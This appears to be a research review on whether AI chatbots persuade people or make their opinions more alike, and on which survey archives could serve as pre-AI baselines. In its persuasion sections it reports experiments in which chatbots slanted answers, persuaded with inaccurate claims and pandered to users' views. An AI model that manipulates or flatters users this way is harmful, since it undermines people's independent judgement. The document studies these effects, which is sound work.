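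The sample is a small group of young people from one university. The researchers chose scenarios that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale, so that opinions had room to move in either direction. Views on the death penalty or abortion would probably move less. The most serious problem with the two-week result is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle.

### Regression to the mean

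*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose a participant's settled view is that the teacher with the ruler deserves a 7, but her answers vary by a point from day to day. On a day when she answers 8, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later she answers 7, as she would have done without the conversation, but the chatbot appears to have persuaded her. Anyone who selects high ratings will include some that were high by chance, and these will tend to fall, just as selected low ratings will tend to rise. The chatbot also argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, so its effect is hard to separate from regression to the mean.

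Comparing these ratings with the average for all neutral conversations does not correct for regression to the mean. That average can stay flat even if regression is strong, because the downward drift of high starting ratings and the upward drift of low ones largely cancel out. The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. It counts any movement towards the middle as success for the persuading chatbot, but for the neutral one it counts upward movement as positive and downward movement as negative, so regression can cancel out.

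Teng and colleagues respond to this in their supplement by splitting the neutral conversations into those with starting ratings above and below 5, so that they compare conversations with similar starting ratings. Ratings changed immediately after the conversation only where the chatbot had tried to persuade. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, because regression to the mean should have changed ratings in the neutral conversations too.

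To measure change over the following two weeks, the researchers compared the second rating with the third. High ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, as regression predicts, while those in the persuasion condition did not. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted and was independent of regression. But if the persuasion group's ratings stayed the same while the neutral group's fell towards them, the gap between the groups narrowed. Part of the drop that participants still showed after two weeks would have happened without the chatbot. Estimating the rest would require comparing the change from first rating to last between the two sets of high ratings, and the supplement doesn't include that comparison. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the published averages overstate how much.

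The researchers could have avoided this difficulty by choosing the direction of argument at random, regardless of the first rating. The chatbot would then have argued against the drift as often as with it.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The large experiments on political persuasion do not have this flaw, because the researchers decided in advance which side the chatbot would argue for. Regression to the mean affects both the people who talked to the chatbot and the control group, so comparing the two groups removes it.

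The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots are the three in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. Talking with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than reading a 200-word argument it had written.

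The researchers also varied how the models tried to persuade. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

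Information seems to be what persuades people outside Britain too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI systems won over voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Chatbots also answer ordinary questions with a lot of facts. If their choice of facts favours one side, as GPT-4o's apparently did on the Seattle strike, they may have some of the same influence without any instruction to persuade.

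*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. People from an ordinary online panel moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models averaged about 14, even though the debaters had helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a human.

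The models' main advantage was probably volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, a model did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinion moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

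These are the largest effects in this literature, but they come from unusual circumstances. Participants volunteered for paid studies, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive. Few people spend 14 minutes debating a single policy with a chatbot instructed to win. The 14-point effect surely overstates how much one everyday conversation changes opinion.

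### What remains after months

In the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. An earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs included a follow-up at two months, the longest for any conversational AI until September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their contest between humans and AI. About ten months had passed since the conversation for most of those who replied, and at least five months for all of them.

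Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, talking with the AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points. At the follow-up, the difference from the control group was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About two thirds of the original participants returned, at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human. The AI's advantage over humans remained when the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out.

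The experiments with writing assistants left open whether people had changed their minds or only wanted to appear consistent. For persuasive chatbots, the 1.9-point difference, though small, shows that at least some of the effect is a real change of opinion that an interviewer could still find the following year. Hardly anyone would adjust an answer to match a conversation from ten months earlier, or to please the researchers who had arranged it.

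Effects on behaviour did not last in the same way. In a separate experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected neither effect.

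The two political follow-ups suggest that most of the effect fades early and the small remainder fades slowly. About 60% disappeared in the first month. At that rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. This comparison is loose, because the experiments used different models and issues, and because the interval around 1.9 points allows for anything from 3% to 26% of the original effect. The later result is also no evidence that weaker influences last equally well. Rahman's participants had lost most of their shift within minutes, and that shift was in which values they put first, not in their opinion about a policy.

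An annual survey would pick up more than this remainder if people kept having similar conversations. Someone who talks with a chatbot about immigration every month would have some recent influence as well as traces of older ones. None of these experiments followed people through months of repeated conversations on one subject, so they can't show whether the effects add up, level off or stop once a person has heard the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that mass persuasion usually depends more on differences in exposure to a message than on differences in its persuasiveness. A weak slant in millions of daily answers could therefore affect a country more than a few very persuasive conversations, but there are no long follow-ups on weak slants.

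The table lists the experiments by how hard the chatbot tried to persuade. The effects are in the units the researchers used. If answers on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the 1.9-point effect that remained after ten months would be about *d* = 0.06.

| Study | Model | Slant | Immediate effect | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o | None requested, but the summaries leaned liberal | *d* = 0.14 compared with Wikipedia | None reported |
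| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | None requested | *d* = 0.37 to 0.51 towards personal values | Next task in the same session: no significant difference |
| Teng and colleagues | Doubao 1.5 Pro | Towards the middle of the scale | 0.5 points more lenient or 1.25 points stricter, out of 9 | 14–16 days: 0.7 and 1.5 points, partly regression to the mean |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | Side fixed in advance | Up to 11.8 points out of 100 | One month: 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained |
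| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Side fixed in advance | 12.9 points out of 100 among people who returned | 5–10 months: 1.9 points |

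## Whether AI makes opinions more alike

Much of the evidence that AI is making people think alike shows only that chatbots give everyone similar answers, or that people who write with AI produce similar texts. People can still disagree in both cases. If a chatbot gives all its users the same summary of the arguments about nuclear power, they can write different essays by picking different arguments from it. If they hand in the summary unedited, their essays will match, but their answers to a pollster may differ as much as before.

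Chatbots' answers are the easiest to study because researchers can collect a million of them without recruiting anyone. Few studies measure people's opinions or values, and even fewer compare these views with what the same people write. Rahman and colleagues did both and found weak signs of convergence in participants' values but none in the advice they wrote.

### Measuring disagreement in a survey

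In June 1995, 86% of Americans agreed that people in their country used to have more in common and share more values. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, checked this impression against twenty years of answers from the General Social Survey and the National Election Survey. They chose four measures to look for growing disagreement, and the same measures can detect homogenization if they move in the opposite direction.

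*Variance*, the square of the standard deviation, grows as answers spread out. *Kurtosis* helps distinguish a single cluster of answers from two. To calculate it, researchers take the average fourth power of the answers' distances from the mean, divide by the square of the variance, and subtract 3. The result is 0 for a bell curve and positive for a sharper peak, and it approaches −2 as answers split into two clusters with none between them. The *gap between groups* is the difference between their average answers.

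In an invented example, 50 supporters of party A and 50 of party B answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the number of people who chose an answer, followed by how many of them support A and how many support B.

| Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey, one hump | Later survey, two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (12 A, 8 B) | 5 (3 A, 2 B) | 0 |
| 2 | 20 (11 A, 9 B) | 20 (11 A, 9 B) | 40 (35 A, 5 B) |
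| 3 | 20 (10 A, 10 B) | 50 (25 A, 25 B) | 20 (10 A, 10 B) |
| 4 | 20 (9 A, 11 B) | 20 (9 A, 11 B) | 40 (5 A, 35 B) |
| 5 | 20 (8 A, 12 B) | 5 (2 A, 3 B) | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kurtosis | −1.3 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Gap between parties | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Variance falls by the same amount in both later surveys, because few people or none still choose 1 or 5. But the parties' answers have become almost the same in one survey, while the gap between the parties has tripled in the other. An analyst who looked only at variance would miss this difference and report equal homogenization. Total variance is the sum of the variance within parties and the variance between them. In the two-camp survey, the variance within parties fell from 1.96 to 0.44, while the variance between them rose from 0.04 to 0.36.

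American opinion has shown a milder version of this. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, applied the 1996 method to newer data and found little evidence that attitudes in general had polarized since the early 1970s. Baldassarri and Gelman (2011), in *Partisans Without Constraint*, report that attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, although the electorate had become more partisan. A researcher looking for AI's influence therefore has to examine each party separately as well as the whole country.

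DiMaggio and colleagues also measured how strongly answers to different questions are correlated. When people's views of premarital sex predict their views of abortion well, disagreement on one issue can reinforce disagreement on the other. If everyone instead took an extreme position on every issue but chose the side by flipping a coin, each question would show maximum polarization. Yet no lasting camps could form, because two people who disagreed on one issue would be as likely as not to agree on the next.

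*Cronbach's alpha* measures this, and normally runs from 0 (unrelated answers) to 1. For *k* questions, it is *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − the sum of the questions' variances / the variance of people's total scores). If two questions each have a variance of 2 and their answers are unrelated, the total scores have a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the totals is 4.8 and alpha is 0.33. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 6.4 and alpha is 0.75. The number of people choosing each answer could be identical in all three cases. A chatbot that leans the same way on many issues might raise alpha, because its heaviest users would shift in that direction on all of them.

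People who answer "don't know" complicate all four measures. DiMaggio and colleagues left them out, and warned that polarization would look too high if moderates increasingly gave that answer. Chatbots could make it look too low if people who used to say "don't know" now look an issue up and choose a middle answer. The variance would then fall even though nobody who already had an opinion had changed it.

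### Measuring similarity between texts

*Jaccard similarity* is a simple measure of how alike two texts are. It is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. "The death penalty should be kept" and "The death penalty should be abolished" share five of seven words, so they score 0.71 even though the writers disagree.

*Cosine similarity* is meant to compare meaning rather than wording. A language model converts each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that resembles the lists for texts with related meanings. Researchers treat the lists as directions in space and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. The two sentences about the death penalty would probably score high on this measure too, because they are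 about the same subject. A rise in either kind of similarity therefore doesn't prove that writers agree more.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) applied both measures to human and AI-generated answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The AI answers were more alike by both measures, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.125, compared with 0.099 for the human answers, and an average cosine similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347. Yet a typical AI answer mentioned four themes, compared with only one in a typical human answer.

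A single AI answer would therefore give a reader more ideas than a single human answer, but a hundred AI answers would be more repetitive than a hundred human ones. Length may explain part of the difference in similarity. The median AI answer was 31 words long and the median human answer 12, and two answers that each cover four themes are more likely to overlap than two that each cover one. Still, people made some specific demands more often than the AI did. For example, 29.6% of people wanted their data deleted, a demand that appeared in 11.1% of the AI answers.

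### How alike chatbots' answers are

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided measures of similarity by asking for one-word answers. He put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 language models from more than twenty developers, generally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's recorded examples in 18 of 20 categories. Switching to a competitor's chatbot often won't change the default answer.

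The agreement persisted without the one-word limit, with 95% of the replies about trees still naming the oak first. The models also did not simply reproduce how often words occur in ordinary text. Their most common answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. A program that picked among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text would give the most common answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. In three model families with released intermediate versions, Parikh found that most of the change came with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers.

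*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) suggests one reason a model's answers to political questions might also become concentrated. Suppose that 60% of people hold one opinion and 40% another, and that training rewards a model whenever its answer matches the user's opinion. A model that answers in the same proportions as the population matches the user 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the majority's answer does so 60% of the time. Training for accuracy could therefore remove the minority's opinion from the answers even if the model has learned the true proportions.

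Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration as if they were particular kinds of Americans. The models gave minority opinions less often than people did in the 2020 American National Election Studies. This result fits the researchers' explanation, but they did not test it by changing how a model is trained.

Evidence from longer answers is more disputed. According to Parikh's summary, Jiang and colleagues used 26,000 open-ended questions and found that models repeated both themselves and one another. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence with a stricter comparison and found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers exceeded the embedding similarity threshold Jiang's team had used. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect but did not eliminate it.

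Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that chatbots' answers have become more varied. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, they tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They used software to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning.

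The researchers then calculated the *Hill-Shannon diversity* of the claims, or the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the answers score 4, but if one makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the score is 1.18. Stopping collection early makes a model with many rare claims look less varied than it is, so the researchers also trimmed the samples until each was about equally complete.

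Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest jumps came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Giving models search results raised their average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. But even GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. Wright and colleagues regard this gap as a minimum, because they collected a less complete sample of the claims on the web pages.

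However, the researchers ran the Google searches on 1 January 2026, when some of the pages may already have contained AI-written text, so the results are not a baseline from before AI. The comparison also covers what many people would see in total, whereas few individuals read 40 pages about a topic. Someone who replaces one web page with one chatbot answer may well see more claims than before.

These results contradict Parikh's less than they seem to. Wright and colleagues measured how much a single model's answers vary when people ask in different ways, while Parikh measured whether different models give the same answer. A new model can mention more facts about the Berlin Wall than its predecessor and still name the oak when asked for a tree. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had moved closer to the common answer over successive releases, while the most recent Claude models had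 moved away from it. He found no general trend after accounting for model size. For opinion, neither measure is quite right, since a chatbot could cite a wider range of facts about nuclear weapons every year and always reach the same conclusion.

### What happens to people's own texts

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared archived answers that people had written for three studies before ChatGPT's release with answers from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that people had used more concrete and emotional language, including more dehumanising descriptions of Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models wrote about the same subjects in neutral, abstract terms.

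This comparison depends on the date of the archive. About a third of the online participants whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed said they had used AI tools to help with written survey answers, so answers collected today are no longer a reliable sample of human writing. But the study compares people with models, not people before and after AI, so it indicates what would happen if respondents let a chatbot answer for them. Co-author Janet Xu told Zulkey that she worries less about people who use AI only to express an opinion they already have than about those who ask it for the opinion. To find out how much people's own answers have changed, researchers would have to ask new respondents the old questions and make sure they write without help.

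In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to write with or without autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Participants wrote English texts of at least 50 words: descriptions of their favourite food, their favourite public figure and how they celebrate a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

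The Indians wrote more like the Americans when they had the assistant's suggestions. The change was partly in content, such as more Western foods among their favourites, and partly in style, as they described their own food and festivals the way an outsider might. In the 1996 scheme's terms, the gap between groups shrank. The assistant also saved the Americans more time than it saved the Indians, perhaps because its suggestions to the Americans needed less correcting.

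The favourite-food task comes close to measuring an opinion, since a pollster could ask the same question. But someone who accepts a suggested dish to finish a paid task may not like it any better, and the researchers did not ask participants again without the assistant. The groups were also small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided. Still, the direction of the change is plausible given what models have learned. Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers on topics specific to eight countries with the English and local-language Wikipedias. The answers matched the English Wikipedia significantly better for five countries, and the local-language one significantly better for none.

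### Whether chatbots draw people towards the centre

The best-known argument about opinions is that chatbots make people more moderate. John Burn-Murdoch made it in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a passage in which he compares chatbots with radio and television, which elites and experts dominated because they were so expensive to run.

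To test the idea, Burn-Murdoch simulated conversations between the most widely used chatbots and people whose views came from tens of thousands of real answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew users towards the centre-left, and xAI's Grok drew them towards the centre-right. Most users of the first three would move slightly left, but those on the far left would move right. Burn-Murdoch reports that the pattern holds after allowing for chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

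Supporters of the argument offer two explanations. MediaCat UK's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* points to training data, since chatbots rely heavily on sources such as Wikipedia. Kotran (2026) adds in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that AI companies' most important customers are businesses, whose lawyers and bankers need accurate answers.

A simulation is a good way to find out where chatbots' answers lie politically, because it can give every chatbot the same thousands of starting positions, which would be very expensive with real participants. But it can't measure how far people would move towards those answers. If a simulation assumes that users move towards a chatbot's answers, a chatbot whose answers lie near the centre will appear to moderate anyone with extreme views. If everyone moved a tenth of the way towards the same point, the standard deviation of their opinions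 would fall by 10% and the variance by 19%, but neither would change if they ignored the chatbot.

The result also depends on who uses which chatbot. If Democrats move a small fraction of the way towards a centre-left chatbot, and Republicans move the same fraction of the way towards a centre-right one, the gap between the parties shrinks on questions where they are further apart than the chatbots and grows where they are closer together than the chatbots.

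Simulated users played by a language model are also doubtful substitutes for people. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites one comparison in which ChatGPT's simulated answers varied less than those of the corresponding groups of people, and another in which the answers of 43 models were more evenly scattered than people's. Researchers therefore can't correct for the error by assuming it always runs in one direction. Real users also choose what to ask chatbots and how to phrase it, rather than following a standard list of policy questions, and many never bring up politics.

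Others reject the argument itself. UnHerd (2026) calls Burn-Murdoch's analysis questionable at best, and Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, predict the opposite. *AI Pandering* (2026) notes that a chatbot, unlike a traditional search engine, adapts its replies to what the user has already written. It could therefore drive liberals and conservatives further apart by giving them different accounts of the same events.

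Experiments with real people don't settle whether AI makes opinions more alike. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made political writing look more extreme. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot brought moral judgements closer together, but it had instructions to argue towards the middle.

Later rounds of the kind of survey Burn-Murdoch used to simulate users could test his prediction. If he is right, opinions should have converged most among heavy chatbot users. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would then show whether everyone is moving towards the same centre or each party towards its own.

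## Which archives can serve as baselines

To test Burn-Murdoch's prediction, or any other claim about AI's effect on a country's opinions, researchers need a survey in which comparable people answered the same questions before AI tools spread. For moral questions in the United States, the General Social Survey is the strongest candidate. It has five decades of repeated wording and a random sample of households. But it has no panel that spans ChatGPT's release, and its methods changed just before then.

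### Who answers the General Social Survey, and what they answer

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972. According to NORC, the survey covers adults living in households and excludes people in institutions and group quarters. American official statistics count college dormitories as group quarters, so the survey may under-represent students, who are among the heaviest users of AI. NORC interviewed only in English until it added Spanish in 2006. In the first three surveys, interviewers filled quotas within each city block. NORC later replaced this method with fully random selection, which *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting* describes as superior. These changes complicate comparisons with the 1970s but hardly affect a comparison that starts in 2018.

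NORC ran the survey almost every year until 1994 and has run it in even-numbered years since, except that the pandemic pushed the 2020 round into 2021. Interviews last about 90 minutes. Part of that time goes to a core of questions that NORC repeats in the same words, including these:

| Subject | Question, in summary | Answers offered | First asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations | Is sex between two adults of the same sex wrong? | Four, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all" | 1973 |
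| Abortion | Should a woman be able to have a legal abortion in each of seven circumstances, one of them being that she wants it for any reason? | Yes or no | 1972 ("any reason" from 1977) |
| Capital punishment | Do you favour the death penalty for murder? | Favour or oppose | 1974 in the present wording |
| Free speech | Should a communist, an opponent of religion or a racist be allowed to speak in your community? | Yes or no | 1972 (racist from 1976) |
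| Trust | Can most people be trusted? | They can, or you can't be too careful | 1972 |

To look for homogenization, researchers need graded answers, which only the first of these questions has. For abortion, though, they can build a scale from 0 to 7 by counting how many of the seven circumstances a person accepts.

NORC has more core questions than fit into one interview, so since 1988 it has put many of them to a random two thirds of each sample. If the questions form three sets, for example, one third of respondents answer sets 1 and 2, another third sets 2 and 3, and the rest sets 1 and 3. At least a third of the sample is then asked both questions in any pair, so researchers can calculate how strongly the answers are correlated. The main sample in 2024 was 3,309 people, so about 2,200 would have been asked any one of these questions, and about 1,100 would have been asked both questions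 in a pair from different sets.

This design makes Cronbach's alpha harder to calculate, because nobody answers all three sets and nobody has a total score. Researchers can still work out what the variance of the totals would have been. It equals the sum of the questions' variances plus twice the sum of their covariances, and a covariance needs only people who answered both questions. (A covariance is the correlation between two answers multiplied by their two standard deviations.)

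The survey has also included panels. NORC started new panels in 2006, 2008 and 2010 and interviewed the members of each three times, two years apart. In 2020 it reinterviewed people from the 2016 and 2018 rounds, and after that year's election it worked with the American National Election Studies to question some of them again. All of these interviews took place well before ChatGPT's release, so they show how often individuals change their answers without AI, but not whether the same people have changed since.

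The closest thing to a panel since then is a web survey from August to October 2025, in which 1,065 participants in the 2024 round answered further questions. NORC's *What's New in 2024* lists abortion, cultural values and social networks among the survey's subjects. Both the 2024 round and the web survey took place after ChatGPT's release, so comparing them provides no baseline from before AI.

### The last round before ChatGPT

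| Round | Fieldwork | How people answered | Position relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | April to November 2018 | Face to face | Four years before |
| 2021 | December 2020 to May 2021 | Mostly online, some by phone | Entirely before |
| 2022 | May to December 2022 | Face to face, online or by phone | Before, apart from the last three weeks |
| 2024 | April to December 2024 | Face to face, online or by phone | After |
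| 2026 | In progress in July 2026 | Online, among other ways | After |

The 2022 round is a better baseline in practice than 2021, although 2021 is the last round completed before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was available only for the final three weeks of the 2022 fieldwork, so few respondents can have tried it, and even fewer can have changed their views on a subject like abortion because of it. An analyst with access to interview dates could drop the late interviews as a check. The 2022 and 2024 rounds also share a design, in which NORC randomly chose whether to offer each household the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that the two sequences gave equivalent estimates.

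The 2018 round is the last with the traditional design, and the 2021 round differs from those before and after it because of the pandemic. NORC warns that differences between the rounds since 2021 and the earlier trend may come from its changes in method. An analyst who wants a long run of comparable numbers will therefore stop in 2018, but measuring change from the latest opinions before AI means starting in 2022. A cautious study would report both comparisons.

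The 2026 round should provide the first data from a time when nearly half of American adults had used ChatGPT. In July 2026, invited households could answer the questionnaire online, and NORC has not announced any data from the round. It published the 2022 and 2024 data each in the May after fieldwork ended. If it keeps to that schedule, it will publish the 2026 data in about May 2027.

None of the 2024 modules that NORC describes is about how much people use AI. A new module on digital societies covers internet use and attitudes to technology and the media. The survey did include questions about opinions of AI, since NORC (2026) lists a conference poster that uses the 2024 data to examine how people feel about AI replacing human work. But these opinions don't show how much people use AI, because someone who dislikes that prospect may still use a chatbot every day. Unless the 2026 questionnaire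 includes questions about use, researchers will have to estimate exposure from characteristics such as age and education, which are related to moral opinions for many reasons besides AI.

### Other surveys

| Series | Last round before AI | Moral content | Panel component | Mode of that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (many countries) | Wave 7, mostly 2017–2022 | How justifiable abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and other acts are, from 1 to 10 | None | Mostly face to face |
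| European Social Survey | Round 10, 2020–2022 | Schwartz's values, acceptance of gay men and lesbians, trust | Separate web panel in some countries | Face to face, or self-completion in some countries |
| British Social Attitudes | 2022 (autumn) | Same-sex relations, premarital sex, abortion | Separate panel drawn from past respondents | Online, with a phone option |
| American National Election Studies | 2020 | Abortion, rights of same-sex couples, death penalty | Same people in 2016, 2020 and 2024 | Online, by phone or by video |

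The World Values Survey has the best questions for measuring homogenization, because a ten-point scale leaves a lot of room for answers to bunch together. Its dates are a weakness, because interviews for a wave take place in different years in different countries. The American interviews for wave 7 date from 2017, so any change between then and wave 8 also includes the effects of the pandemic and two presidential elections.

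*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional wave 8 data from 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. The new questionnaire asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, a judgement the paper distinguishes from adoption. This question therefore doesn't give wave 8 a direct measure of exposure either, but the wave can supply later readings on the moral items for any country that also took part in wave 7.

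For Europe, the European Social Survey includes the same kind of values questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues gave their participants, who shifted briefly towards achievement and power after a conversation with a chatbot. If everyday use has a lasting effect of that sort, Europeans should give those values higher priority in later rounds than in round 10. British Social Attitudes has the best-timed baseline, since its 2022 fieldwork ended about a month before ChatGPT came out. However, it switched from face-to-face interviews to the web only in 2020, so its longer trend has the same kind of break as the American one.

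The American National Election Studies are the only one of these archives with a panel interviewed both before and after the release. The panel could show whether a person who opposed abortion in 2020 accepted it in 2024. ANES (2025) left the panel's answers out of the data it published in February 2025 and promised them for later. The panel represents citizens who were already 18 at the 2016 election, so its youngest members were about 26 by the 2024 election, and it misses the younger adults, who use AI most. It also excludes non-citizens, whom the General Social Survey includes, so an analyst who combines the two surveys first has to remove non-citizens from the General Social Survey data.

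### What fixed answers leave out

All these surveys consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, which make rounds easy to compare but record people's conclusions without their reasons. Suppose that in 2022 most opponents of the death penalty said the state might execute an innocent person, and that in 2026 most of them say it is cruel and unusual punishment because a chatbot tends to mention that first. They would answer "oppose" to NORC's question both times. Bhat and colleagues found this kind of change in essays people wrote with an assistant, where its suggestions altered which topics they discussed as well as which side they took.

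Surveys also rarely record how long anyone thought. For 2024, NORC has published the times at which respondents moved from one section of the questionnaire to the next, but it warns that it has not cleaned this file as it cleaned its main data and that the times may be inconsistent. Even accurate times would be weak evidence of how much thought went into an answer, because someone who takes two seconds to answer a question about abortion may have made up their mind years ago.

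Archives also lack answers to questions that nobody had thought to ask. Organisations usually add a question once its subject has become controversial, when opinion may already have been shifting for years. This is a particular problem for AI because pollsters in 2021 weren't interested in some of the moral habits it might change. For example, the main surveys have no record of whether people then thought it dishonest to send a friend a condolence letter that somebody else had written.

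Free-text answers fill part of the gap because researchers can use them to study questions that the original interviewers never considered. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared archived answers with chatbots' versions. The American National Election Studies have for decades asked people to explain in their own words what they like and dislike about the parties and candidates. NORC's 2025 follow-up also asked people to name the most important issues facing the country, but too late to provide a baseline.

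In that follow-up, NORC had respondents sort their own answers into its categories, then had human coders and three language models sort the same answers. If an archive keeps only the categories, and people assigned them in 2020 but a language model assigned them in 2026, a change in the totals may reflect the change of coder. If the archive also keeps the original text, researchers can have the same coder categorize both sets of answers.

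*Deliberative polls* come closer to recording considered opinion. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. NORC recruited the participants for one of the largest, America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas in September 2019. Such an event gives two baselines, one for people's first answers and another for their answers after several days of thought. Comparing a new event with an earlier one could show whether people now arrive with different arguments or are harder to persuade. But few such events have been held, they cover only a handful of policies, and a weekend with strangers and experts is very unlike ordinary life.

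On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", users describe a quarrel, and thousands of strangers vote on who was in the wrong and explain why, without any researcher asking. The comments are dated, go back to before 2022, and cover everyday dilemmas that national surveys leave out. They contain a lot of evidence about how people argue, but they give poor estimates of how many people hold a view, because commenters choose to take part and can see one another's verdicts. Chatbots may also have written some of the later comments, so a change in the forum could mean that people reason differently or that fewer of the comments come from people.

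### Filling the gaps with a language model

Researchers can estimate the answers missing from an archive instead of looking for another one. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, did this for the General Social Survey with a model trained on its answers from 1972 to 2021. The easiest of the three tasks they distinguish is predicting a respondent's answer to a question they skipped. The next is *retrodiction*, or predicting answers to a question in a year when the survey did not include it. The hardest is predicting answers to a question that has never been in the survey.

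For each prediction, the model combines three lists of 50 numbers, which represent the question, the respondent and the year. An existing language model such as Alpaca-7B, which is not trained further, produces the first list from the question's wording. The other two lists start out random, and training adjusts them until the model reproduces people's actual answers. The model might learn, for example, that a respondent from 2004 resembles people who supported same-sex marriage in years when NORC asked about it. It then outputs the probability that this respondent would have supported it too. Kim and Lee estimate national opinion by averaging these probabilities with the survey's weights.

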